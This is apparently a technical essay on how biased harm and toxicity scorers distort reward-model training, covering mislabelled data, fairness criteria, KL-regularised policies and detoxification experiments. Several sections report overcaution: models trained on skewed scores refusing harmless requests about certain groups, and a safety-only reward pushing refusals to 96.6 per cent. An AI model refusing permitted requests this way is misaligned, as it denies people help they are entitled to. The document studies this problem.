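The two papers' rates for gay and lesbian people differ by 9 points, although each paper counted about 11,000 comments from the same dataset. Both rank their three shared identities in the same order, so I would trust the ranking more than the rates themselves. The earlier Wikipedia data implied a much higher rate, 58 per cent, for comments containing the word "gay". A base rate describes a particular sample of text, so a developer can't assume it also holds for what a chatbot writes.

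*Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) points out that a toxic comment in this dataset may mention one group but be aimed at somebody else. An insulting reply to a homophobe that mentions gay people can count towards their toxicity rate. This might be why the rate for heterosexual people is so high, since commenters probably mention them mostly in arguments about homosexuality.

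The choice of comments could affect the rates too. Borkan and colleagues had people label 450,000 comments for identity, and used earlier models to select some of them so that raters would see identity content often. If those models found hostile mentions of an identity more easily than casual ones, the rates are too high.

### Anthropic's preference data

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the Helpful and Harmless dataset, the Anthropic data that Kumar's team used for some of their reward models. For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and chose the better of two answers. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, without guidelines on what counted as harm. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the prompts of the harmless part, while "old", "young" and "American"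 appear more often in those of the helpful part.

The auditors read about 4,200 of the preferred answers in the harmless part. Only 11.8 per cent declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5 per cent were harmless because the model had failed to answer, for example by repeating the question. The remaining 43.7 per cent were harmful, and the workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse. (When the auditors labelled 400 answers a second time, the totals barely changed, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

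Most of these choices are correct labels, because the workers were asked which answer was worse and may well have answered correctly. A developer introduces an error if they later treat every preferred answer as harmless. The failed answers are a problem even for pairwise training, because they teach a model to favor answers that fail to understand prompts of this kind.

To see what models learn from the data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older language models on it using Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They then put 50 identity terms into 25 harmless questions. GPT-2 Large refused 92 per cent of the time when the term was "African American" and 88 per cent when it was "Hispanic", but 30 per cent for "young" and 20 per cent for "older".

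The researchers also retrained the models without the 4 per cent of examples whose prompts contained an identity term. On a standard test of safe prompts, GPT-2's refusals fell from 34 to 23 per cent and OPT 2.7B's from 26 to 21, while Pythia 2.8B's rose from 16 to 17. But GPT-2's refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61 to 49 per cent, so the filtering may have made it less likely to refuse any prompt. The large differences between identity terms are better evidence that the models had learned something about groups. However, the researchers detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear in confused answers. Much larger models might also learn less crude associations from the same data.

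### What wrong labels conceal

Suppose the raters in our running example made a mistake like the one with dialect. Of the 300 comments about A that they labelled harmful, 100 are harmless, and all their other labels are right. The true base rate for A is then 20 per cent, not 30. We can compare two scorers that give every comment either 0 or 1. One copies the raters, mistakes included, and the other is always right. Neither makes any mistakes about B.

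| Comments about A | Copies the raters | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, by the labels | 0 of 700 (0%) | 0 of 700 (0%) |
| False negative rate, by the labels | 0 of 300 (0%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |
| Comments scored 0 but labelled harmful | 0 of 700 (0%) | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |
| True false positive rate | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 0 of 800 (0%) |
| True false negative rate | 0 of 200 (0%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |
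| Comments scored 1 that are truly harmful | 200 of 300 (67%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

Measured against the labels, the scorer that copies them is perfectly calibrated and has equal error rates for both groups. The scorer that is always right looks miscalibrated and seems to miss a third of the harmful comments about A but none about B. A developer who trusted the labels would reject this second scorer, or retrain it until it penalised the 100 harmless comments.

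The same thing happens with finer scores. If a third of the "harmful" labels for A are wrong at every score, a comment about A with a score of 0.6 has only a 40 per cent chance of being harmful. Every score for A is then 1.5 times what it should be, and so is the penalty if the reward subtracts the score. A calibration check would not detect the error, because it uses the same labels.

Error rates hide part of the problem in a similar way. Our original scorer flagged 140 of the 700 comments about A labelled harmless and 270 of the 300 labelled harmful. If 90 of those 270 were among the 100 harmless comments mislabelled as harmful, the test counted 90 false positives as correct flags. The scorer's false positive rate for A would then be 230 out of 800, or 29 per cent instead of 20. Its rate for B is still 5 per cent, so it would be almost six times as likely to flag a harmless comment about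 A as one about B, rather than the four times that the test showed.

A swap test needs no labels, so it may catch what these checks miss. If the raters objected to the 100 comments because they name A, the copying scorer will give those comments lower scores when B replaces A. But if the raters misread a dialect or a reclaimed word, changing the group's name won't affect the score, so the scorer will pass the test.

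### Matching the criterion to the skew

Wrong labels are one of three ways that our running example could have ended up with labelled base rates of 30 and 10 per cent, even if comments about the two groups are equally likely to be harmful in the world at large:

- **Wrong labels.** Raters mark harmless comments about A as harmful.
- **Selection by label.** The developer takes many of the comments about A from posts that moderators had removed for being harmful, so harmful ones are overrepresented.
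- **Selection by content.** The developer finds comments about A by searching for insults. Comments with insults are overrepresented, but each one is as likely to be harmful as a similar comment about B.

Anthis and Veitch prove that, under certain assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a different group criterion for each way the training data became skewed. They use causal graphs, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. For a comment, let A be the group it names, W the part of its text that doesn't depend on the group, H its true harm, Y its label, and S whether it gets into the dataset.

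| Source of the skew | Causal graph | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | W → H → Y ← A | Demographic parity |
| Selection by label | W → Y → S ← A | Equalized odds |
| Selection by content | Y ← W → S ← A | Calibration (between groups) |

In the first graph, the rest of the text determines the true harm, and both the true harm and the group affect the label. In the second and third graphs, the text determines the label. The label and the group determine which comments the developer collects in the second graph, while the text and the group determine this in the third. In all three graphs, the group also affects the words that name it.

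A counterfactually fair scorer can use only W, the part of the text that would stay the same if the group A were different. The fairness criterion it satisfies therefore depends on how W and A are related in the data.

In the case of wrong labels, the only path from W to A runs through H to Y, where the arrow from H meets the arrow from A. Two causes of the same effect need not be related, so across all comments W has the same distribution for both groups. Any score based only on W then also has the same distribution for both groups, which is demographic parity. Conversely, a scorer that also used words affected by A would normally give the groups different score distributions, so a scorer that satisfies demographic parity must use only W, barring an exact coincidence.

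Looking only at comments with the same label breaks this independence. Biased raters labelled some harmless comments about A as harmful, so the comments about A with that label are milder on average than those about B. For example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 comments about each group are truly harmful, and raters wrongly label another 200 about A as harmful. A perfect scorer flags 10 per cent of the comments about each group, as demographic parity requires. But it misses 200 of the 300 comments labelled harmful about A and none of those about B, which violates equalized odds. Among the comments it doesn't flag, 22 per cent of those about A are labelled harmful, compared with none of those about B, which violates calibration.

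With selection by label, the developer has collected too many harmful comments about A, but they are still typical of harmful comments about A. Among comments with the same label, W therefore has the same distribution in both groups, and an invariant scorer has equal error rates. The scorer's calibration on the sample is misleading, however. If the developer kept every harmful comment about A but only a quarter of the harmless ones, a comment about A with a 20 per cent chance of being harmful outside the sample would have a 50 per cent chance within it.

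The earlier example of the multicalibrated scorer fits selection by content. Insults were more common in comments about A but were no more often harmful there than in comments about the other group, so the scorer was invariant and calibrated despite its unequal false positive rates. Invariance and calibration are equivalent here only if the scorer uses everything in W that helps predict harm. For example, a scorer that gives every comment 0.5 is invariant but not calibrated across the groups, because their base rates differ.

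Anthis and Veitch also show that invariance may reduce accuracy less than it seems to. With selection by content, the best invariant predictor on the skewed data is also the most accurate predictor on unskewed data. The same holds for selection by label if the overall share of each label stays the same. It isn't guaranteed when labels are wrong, because the training data never contains the true labels. In a test on census income data with a simulated group and artificial label errors, an invariant predictor correctly predicted 82.0 per cent of the true labels, compared with 80.3 per cent for an ordinary predictor and 86.7 per cent for one trained on correct labels.

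### Where text breaks the assumptions

The researchers built the data to match the graphs, so their test confirms the mathematics but can't show which graph, if any, fits real comments.

The proofs assume that the association between group and label is "purely spurious", so no part of the text can both depend on the group and affect how harmful the text is. Slurs violate this assumption, because the slur a writer uses depends on the group and makes the comment more harmful. Other identity-dependent text, such as "white power", also violates it.

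They also assume that nothing affects both the group and the rest of the text. This is often reasonable when the data describe people, because few things in a dataset could cause someone's race. But a commenter chooses which group to name, so news of a terrorist attack may prompt comments that are both angrier than usual and more likely to mention Muslims.

A more technical assumption, called faithfulness, rules out effects that cancel exactly. It excludes the base-rate score, which is calibrated but fails every swap test. Training with a penalty on differences in average scores can produce such cancellation, so satisfying the group criterion after this training doesn't show that a model is invariant.

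Finally, each graph has only one source of skew, but the tweets in the dialect study may well have been skewed both by a search for offensive terms and by raters who misread the tweets it found. When there are two sources, no single group criterion is equivalent to invariance.

### Demographic parity when labels are unreliable

Demographic parity is attractive when nobody trusts the labels, because it can be checked without them. Sap and colleagues ran a similar check on 56 million tweets that had no toxicity labels. The classifier trained on the smaller of their two labelled collections gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 39 per cent of being offensive, compared with 19 per cent for tweets in white-aligned English. They counted this difference as bias because they assumed that the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in either dialect.

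That seems a fair starting point for dialects, since people can say anything in either one. It is much less plausible for groups named in a comment, because some groups do attract more abuse. In the mislabelling example, the true base rates are 20 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B. To satisfy demographic parity, a perfectly accurate scorer would have to leave 100 harmful comments about A unflagged, flag 100 harmless ones about B, or do some of each. A scorer can also satisfy the criterion by flagging comments arbitrarily. A difference in average scores is a good reason to check the labels and the sampling, but a developer who trains the difference away before checking may be removing a real difference in harm.

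### Repairing the data

Reweighting can undo skew caused by selection if the developer knows the sampling rates. In the selection-by-label example, counting each harmless comment about A four times would restore the original base rate. Developers often don't know these rates, so they balance the groups instead, as Dixon's team did by adding harmless text.

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, shows that balancing can widen differences in calibration between groups. Surana trained one classifier on Civil Comments normally and another with weights meant to give each combination of identity and label equal influence. The weighting lowered the average score for harmless comments mentioning gay and lesbian people from 0.167 to 0.076, but 4 per cent of these comments now scored above 0.99, where none had before. Calibration error is the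 average gap between the scores and the observed share of toxic comments. With normal training, it was 0.077 higher for comments mentioning white people than for comments mentioning no identity, and the weighting increased this difference to 0.232.

Some loss of calibration is to be expected, since balancing changes the base rates in training but not in the test data. Whether it matters depends on where the original base rates came from. If they came from selection by label, calibration to them was not worth preserving. (The normally trained classifier was itself less well calibrated on all eight identity groups, but some groups were tiny. Only 83 test comments mentioned Jewish people, and with so few comments spread over 15 score ranges, chance alone produces a sizeable calibration error.)

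Weighting schemes cannot identify wrong labels, so those need relabelling. The dialect experiment suggests that better instructions to raters can change many ratings, but *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, warns that telling raters about the author can sometimes encourage their biases. It also describes an automated method that used GPT-3 to convert tweets from a Black-oriented to a white-oriented dialect so that their labels could be corrected. The method depends on the conversion preserving meaning, which was a weak point of the dialect software in the RewardBench test.

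A developer can estimate how many labels are wrong without relabelling everything. If careful raters recheck a random 60 of the 300 comments about A labelled harmful and find 20 harmless, about a third of the 300 are probably mislabelled, give or take 11 percentage points. The careful raters should also recheck some comments labelled harmless, since biased raters may have missed abuse.

Another option is to recruit raters from the group concerned, but the evidence is mixed. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites research in which women were more likely than men to label posts about gender as sexist, and raters unfamiliar with African American English were more likely to label it racist. It also notes that Amazon Mechanical Turk's workforce overrepresents people who don't speak the dialect. But *Annotators with Attitudes* found, contrary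 to its authors' expectations, that raters' own race did not affect their ratings of posts in the dialect. Choosing raters for their knowledge of the dialect may therefore work better than choosing them by race.

These raters would also have to read a lot of abuse about themselves. To limit the harm to raters, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how raters' identities affect their ratings, used Perspective to control how much toxic text was in its sample of 25,500 comments. This precaution is sensible, but it means the sample can't be used to estimate base rates, and any bias in Perspective affects which comments the raters see.

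Sometimes there is no single right label. In the dialect experiment, two workers agreed on whether a tweet could offend anyone only 76 per cent of the time. In the audit of Anthropic's data, one reader thought a lukewarm answer about Black Lives Matter was harmful and another found it acceptable. A majority vote discards this disagreement, whereas Civil Comments keeps the share of raters who found each comment toxic. A scorer trained on these shares can be calibrated to the chance that a rater would object.

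The share still depends on who the raters are. If only one of ten raters speaks a tweet's dialect and six of the other nine call the tweet offensive, the share is at least 0.6 however the dialect speaker rates it. Recording each rater's background with the rating would let a developer see when the only rater who knew the dialect disagreed.

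## How a gap in scores changes what the model writes

Better labels can establish what score a text should get, but the effect of a wrong score depends on how training turns scores into probabilities. That conversion has an exact formula under the standard objective, which is reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model.

### The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty

The best possible policy is

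π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all responses y, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). For any policy π, substituting this into the objective gives

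E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ).

The policy affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived policies of the same form in the 2000s, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. It also shows that maximising reward with no penalty collapses the model into a degenerate distribution.

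For two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the result as a ratio:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [ π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ] × exp( ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) / β ).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the free constant in a Bradley–Terry reward also cancels, so only score gaps between responses to the same prompt affect what the model writes.

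### The three criteria at β = 0.1

Suppose a user asks for a short story, and the reference model is equally likely to write either of two harmless stories, one naming group A and one naming group B. The reward is the negative of the harm score, and the stories are otherwise equally good.

The base-rate score from our running example, which is perfectly calibrated within both groups, gives the story naming A 0.30 and the story naming B 0.10. The gap of 0.20 is twice β, so the story naming B becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the one naming A, and A's share falls from 50 to 12 per cent. Calibration does not require this result. The multicalibrated scorer gives both stories 0.05, because neither contains an insult, and A's share stays at 50 per cent.

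The earlier scores of 0.45 and 0.05 give both groups a false positive rate of zero at a threshold of 0.5. But the gap of 0.40 makes the story naming B about 55 times as likely as the one naming A, and A's share falls to 2 per cent.

Requiring equal average scores for harmless text does not solve this problem. In an earlier example, all harmless comments about A scored 0.2, while three quarters of those about B scored 0 and the rest 0.8, so the averages matched. If the reference model's stories had those scores, A's share would fall to 15 per cent, because the policy would stop writing the stories about B that score 0.8 and write the ones that score 0, and no story about A scores that low.

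A swap-invariant scorer might give both stories 0.45. If these are the only two responses, A's share is then 50 per cent. Now suppose the reference model is equally likely to write a third story that names no group and scores 0.05. After training, this third story accounts for 96 per cent of responses, and the stories naming A and B for about 2 per cent each. The swap test detects no problem here, but the deletion test, which compares a text with a copy that has the identity removed, would show a gap of 0.40.

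The same arithmetic applies to missed harm. Suppose an abusive story scores 0.9 if it is about A and 0.6 if it is about B. The scorer flags both at a threshold of 0.5, so the false negative rates are equal. If the only alternative is an initially equally likely harmless story that scores 0.05, the abusive story would make up 0.02 per cent of responses when it is about A and 0.4 per cent when it is about B, 20 times as much.

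### How small a gap has to be

These results depend heavily on β. The table gives A's share, starting from 50 per cent, for three sizes of gap.

| Gap between the scores | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 49.5% | 45% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 45% | 12% | under 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 12% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

A's share stays above 45 per cent only if the gap is below about a fifth of β. Many developers use a β well below 0.1. Balashankar and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.09. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, used 0.001 in a safety run where the reward for an answer to a harmful prompt was 1 minus the answer's highest score from a moderation classifier. At that β, a gap of 0.002, which was the average swap gap of Garg's most strongly invariant classifier on harmless comments, would cut A's share to 12 per cent.

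(A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a developer should compare the gap with β after combining and rescaling all the terms in the reward.)

The formula describes a perfectly trained policy. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, so the policy may move much less than the table suggests. The network may also be unable to represent the best policy. I therefore read the figures as showing where training pushes the model, not as forecasts of what a particular chatbot will write.

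The training algorithm can also change the formula. GRPO divides the differences between rewards by the rewards' standard deviation within each group of sampled responses. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that this leads to a different best policy. With two responses in a group, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, so a gap of 0.01 has the same effect on training as a gap of 0.40. In larger groups, a small gap between stories naming A and B still has its full effect if their rewards differ for no other reason. If the stories also differ in quality, for example, the standard deviation is larger and the gap has less effect. To recover the exponential formula, a developer has to stop dividing by the standard deviation and replace GRPO's penalty with the ordinary KL divergence.

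### Why harmless requests get refused

In the cases so far, the policy could avoid naming A by writing about something else. If the user asks for a story about A, every real answer names A, and the policy's main alternative is to refuse.

Suppose a refusal earns 0 and a harmless answer earns 0.2 for helpfulness, minus its harm score. The table shows how often the trained policy answers when β is 0.1.

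| Harm score of the answer | Reward | Answered, if the reference model answers 50% of the time | Answered, if it answers 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 82% | 99.8% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 73% | 99.6% |
| 0.30 | −0.10 | 27% | 97.3% |
| 0.45 | −0.25 | 8% | 89.0% |

The base-rate score is 0.30 for harmless answers about A and 0.10 for those about B, so the policy in the third column would answer 27 per cent of requests about A and 73 per cent of those about B. The effect is much smaller if the reference model seldom refuses, but the policy trained from it would still refuse 11 per cent of requests whose answers score 0.45, about fifty times the rate for those that score 0.05.

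A penalty on every response that names A lowers the scores of answers relative to refusals, even when the whole prompt is about A. The penalty would cancel if it applied to every response, but a refusal such as "I can't help with that" doesn't name A. For the same reason, invariance doesn't prevent over-refusal. A scorer that gives 0.45 to harmless answers about every group produces the same high refusal rate for all of them.

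A developer can reduce the problem by raising the reward for helpfulness, but that also makes the policy more likely to give harmful answers. If the bonus rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the policy answers 82 per cent of requests whose answers score 0.45 and half of those whose answers score 0.60, including the harmful ones. A developer can also follow Kim and Kumar, who apply the harm score only to prompts from a harmful set and reward helpfulness alone on harmless ones. This protects harmless requests about A only if nobody has put them in the harmful set by mistake.

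Over-refusal also has causes other than reward gaps. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces it to harmless wording in harmful training requests. When the openly harmful words are removed from a request, some of the remaining phrases still prompt refusals. Harmless requests that the model rejects are closer to those phrases in its internal representation than harmless requests it accepts. A group's name could plausibly become such a trigger if many harmful training requests mention the group. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) instead attributes over-refusal to the base model, which already represents toxic and merely toxic-looking prompts in similar ways before safety training.

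On either account, a model trained to refuse abusive requests about a group may also start refusing harmless ones, even if the scorer rates every answer correctly. The training prompts therefore matter as well as the scorer. *SAVeR$^2$* adds harmless requests that look harmful and rewards the model for recognising that they are harmless and answering them well.

### Picking the best of n responses

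Instead of training the policy, a developer can sample n responses and keep the one with the highest reward. Balashankar and colleagues give the resulting distribution, assuming no ties:

P(y|x) = n · π(y|x) · C(x, y)ⁿ⁻¹,

where C(x, y) is the share of the policy's responses to the prompt that earn less than y. The size of the gap doesn't appear, only the rank. If every story naming A scores 0.101 and every story naming B scores 0.100, A wins only when all n samples name A. Starting from equal shares, that happens 6 per cent of the time with four samples and once in 65,536 with sixteen. Scores of 0.45 and 0.05 give exactly the same result.

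In practice, scores vary within each group. Suppose the harm scores of stories naming B are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 and those of stories naming A from 0.1 to 0.5. One sample in eight is then a story about B with a lower harm score than any story about A. The chance that n samples include no such story is (7/8)ⁿ, and a story about A is chosen in about half of those cases. A story about A is therefore chosen about 29 per cent of the time with four samples and 6 per cent with sixteen. A developer who uses this method should check how a swap changes a response's rank among realistic alternatives, since a small change in score can move it past many of them.

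An attacker can use selection in the other direction by asking many times and keeping the worst answer. If a model writes abuse about B in 1 per cent of its responses, someone who asks 32 times has a 28 per cent chance of getting at least one abusive response. A modest difference in how well a model protects two groups can matter more under such attacks than the average rate suggests.

### Hard thresholds

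A developer can also turn the score into a pass or fail, for example by giving flagged responses −1 and all others 0. Scores of 0.45 and 0.05 then get the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that when rewards are equal, the best policy keeps the reference model's ratio for any β, so A's share stays at 50 per cent.

Error-rate parity is much better suited to this reward. With β at 0.1, a flagged response becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to an unflagged one. If the scorer flags 20 per cent of the harmless stories naming A and 5 per cent of those naming B, the policy keeps 80 per cent of the A stories and 95 per cent of the B stories. A's share is then 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or 46 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the false positive rates were equal. The loss is small because the policy can switch to other stories about A that the scorer doesn't flag.

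That works only if the flags are spread across the responses to each prompt. A false positive rate of 20 per cent could mean that the scorer flags every story about A on one prompt in five, such as those asking for a romance. Stories about A would almost disappear on those prompts. The error rates that matter are therefore those for the reference model's responses to each prompt, which a test on a general collection of comments doesn't measure.

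When a developer uses a threshold, the scores themselves matter as well as the gaps between them. Adding 0.1 to every score under one prompt would move the story at 0.45 above the threshold and leave the one at 0.05 below it. The developer therefore needs a scorer whose scores mean the same thing under every prompt, which makes calibration useful in practice.

Pass-or-fail rewards can cause over-refusal too. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* experiment where a safety classifier supplied the only reward, refusals and safe answers both earned 1. The best policy would therefore have kept the reference model's ratio of refusals to safe answers, but refusals rose from 12.9 to 96.6 per cent on a test made up mostly of harmful prompts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. When a network can't represent the best policy exactly and β is small, training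 tends to concentrate the policy on a few outputs that reliably pass, such as stock refusals, which are easy to learn.

The Qwen team's mixed reward gave unsafe responses at most −10 and refusals at most −5, while other responses kept their helpfulness score. Refusals fell to 5.3 per cent. But the stricter of two judges rated only 86.5 per cent of the new model's responses safe, compared with 99.7 per cent for the model that nearly always refused, so some of the refusals had prevented harm. Even with the mixed reward, if the classifier wrongly marks every answer about group A as unsafe, refusing can still earn up to 5 points more than answering.

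### Separate limits on harm

Another approach keeps the harm score out of the reward and limits it separately. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. Annotators compare pairs of responses for harm and also label each response safe or unsafe. Comparisons alone would leave the costs free to shift by a constant, so the cost model's loss includes a term that pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and that of safe ones below it. This fixes the constant by making zero the boundary between safe and unsafe. Training then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit.

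To enforce the limit, the method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises λ when the average cost is too high and lowers it when there is room to spare. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show that the best policy has the familiar form. In terms of a cost c, it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( ( r(x, y) − λ c(x, y) ) / β ) / Z(x).

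The effect of a given gap now depends on λ. Suppose the stories that score 0.45 and 0.05 are equally helpful, and we use their scores as costs. The reference model's average cost is 0.25.

| Limit on the average cost | λ | A's share | A's share if both costs are 0.10 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.15 | 0.27 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 12.5% | no policy meets the limit |

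With a limit of 0.25, λ is zero and the bias has no effect. Tightening the limit to 0.15 halves A's share. Absolute cost levels matter because adding the same amount to both costs, as in the last column, leaves less room under the limit, so the policy has to write less about A. The same addition would change nothing in the ordinary formula.

Huang and colleagues avoid this by setting the limit relative to the reference model. If the average cost has to fall 0.10 below the reference model's, A's share is 25 per cent even if all costs rise by the same amount, because both averages rise equally. A's share still depends on the gap in cost between A and B.

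In practice, the limit usually applies to the average cost over all prompts. If the model often gives dangerous advice about weapons, λ rises, and the same λ multiplies the gap between harmless stories about A and B. An average also lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The second is unsafe, but the average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero. A model could meet the limit in the same way by being overcautious about A while still writing abuse about B.

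Peng and colleagues instead penalise only the part of each cost above zero. For harmless text this works like a hard threshold, since costs of −1 and −5 both carry no penalty. Fairness then depends on whether harmless text about A gets a positive cost, and how large that cost is.

Neither version guarantees that the finished model stays within its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee to Safe RLHF, but the guarantee is based on the cost model's scores, so any bias in those scores carries over.

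### When the policy's text differs from the test data

Developers usually measure a reward model's calibration and error rates on a fixed set of texts. Training then changes which texts the policy writes, so the reward model's average calibration and error rates can change too.

A scorer's false positive rate can fall without the scorer improving, if training stops the policy from writing the harmless stories that the scorer overrates. Suppose 80 per cent of the reference model's harmless stories about A score 0.05 and the other 20 per cent score 0.55, so the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 is 20 per cent. If the reward is minus the score and β is 0.1, the new policy writes almost none of the stories that score 0.55, and the false positive rate on its output is 0.2 per cent. A developer who tests only the new output will miss the loss of those harmless stories.

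Training the model can make a calibrated scorer miscalibrated. If the harm score is the only reward, training multiplies the probability of all responses to a prompt that have the same score by the same factor, so the share of them that are harmful doesn't change. But most rewards also include helpfulness, and harmful answers may be more helpful in a narrow sense, as a detailed answer to a dangerous question often is. Suppose 10 per cent of the responses that score 0.10 are harmful, and those earn 0.2 more for helpfulness than the harmless ones. At a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of harm by 7.4, so 45 per cent of the new policy's responses with that score are harmful. If this happens only with text about B, a scorer that was calibrated for both groups before training now understates harm to B.

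A larger β limits the shift. Rafailov and colleagues say one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate. Developers can also collect new labels as training proceeds. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds, each with responses from the current model, and from the second round they added prompts that had exposed its weaknesses. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports that the average and spread of the rewards change sharply early in training, and fixes their scale in advance using the starting model's responses. This stabilises training, but it doesn't correct a score that no longer matches the actual risk.

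Invariance is more robust than a criterion based on averages because it applies to each text. If a story and its swapped copy always get the same reward, training keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model, for every value of β, any number of rounds and any mix of texts.

An invariant scorer can still change each group's overall share of stories. Suppose half the reference model's stories about A are crime stories, compared with a tenth of those about B, and the scorer gives crime stories 0.45 and all others 0.05. Training at a β of 0.1 nearly eliminates crime stories, and A's share of all stories falls from 50 to 36 per cent. Among the other stories, the ratio of A to B doesn't change. A's overall share falls because the reference model put A in crime stories more often than B, and crime stories score high.

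The harder problem is knowing whether a scorer is invariant. A swap test covers only the texts it includes, and Garg's classifiers still showed large gaps on identity words outside their list. A trained policy may well write texts unlike any the developer tested, so developers can retest on the policy's own responses during training. For groups that a text names, they can also enforce invariance directly by scoring a response together with all its swapped copies and using the average as the reward. Every copy then gets the same reward, however unusual the text. This requires one extra scoring per identity on the list, and someone must still exclude the texts whose harm depends on the identity.

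## Experiments that trained or steered models with skewed and corrected scores

The formula for the best policy predicts that a language model will write less about a group whose harmless stories get higher harm scores. Real training falls short of that ideal, so only experiments can show whether models do this. The earliest experiments used toxicity classifiers to make small language models write less abuse, which is called "detoxifying" them.

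### Detoxified models in 2021

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. One trained the model further on only harmless comments. PPLM used the gradient of a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generated text. GeDi combined the model's next-word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on harmless text. Filtering sampled ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier scored as least toxic. All four methods relied on labels from Civil Comments, where comments that mention gay people or Muslims are more often toxic than average.

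The researchers then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. If perplexity doubles, the model gives each token (a word or part of a word) half its earlier probability on average. PPLM raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in mainstream, white-aligned English, but 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

The tweets that named minorities came from a separate search, so they may also have covered different subjects. The dialect comparison controls better for subject, because each tweet in African American English had an equivalent in mainstream English. Perplexity again rose more for African American English, and stronger detoxification widened the gap. Ordinary GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions as on the mainstream ones. At the strongest GeDi setting tested,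 the ratio was almost 400, though GeDi at high strength also makes the model's predictions worse in general.

Crowdworkers also compared how the detoxified models and ordinary GPT-2 continued the first halves of 100 tweets. Detoxification reduced toxicity, but all the detoxified models tended to stray from the topic when the tweet was in African American English. Crowdworkers judged GeDi's continuation more on topic than GPT-2's half as often for those tweets as for tweets in mainstream English.

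Xu and colleagues blame the damage on biased labels in the toxicity data. That is plausible, but they didn't repeat the experiment with corrected labels, and some of the damage probably came from applying methods built on news comments to tweets.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered the training data instead. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on web pages after removing every page that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22 per cent of the pages. The researchers measured the damage from filtering by loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

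An unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, with a loss of 3.41 for both, but filtering raised the loss more for text about female actors. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model did best on text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering worsened its predictions most on that text. So filtering created new gaps between groups and widened existing ones, such as the gap between dialects.

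### What the remaining flags were

Welbl's team also had people rate the models' output, and the raters agreed that every method had reduced toxicity. But after strong detoxification, they judged that most continuations Perspective scored above 0.75 were harmless. With the most heavily filtered model, 30.2 per cent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

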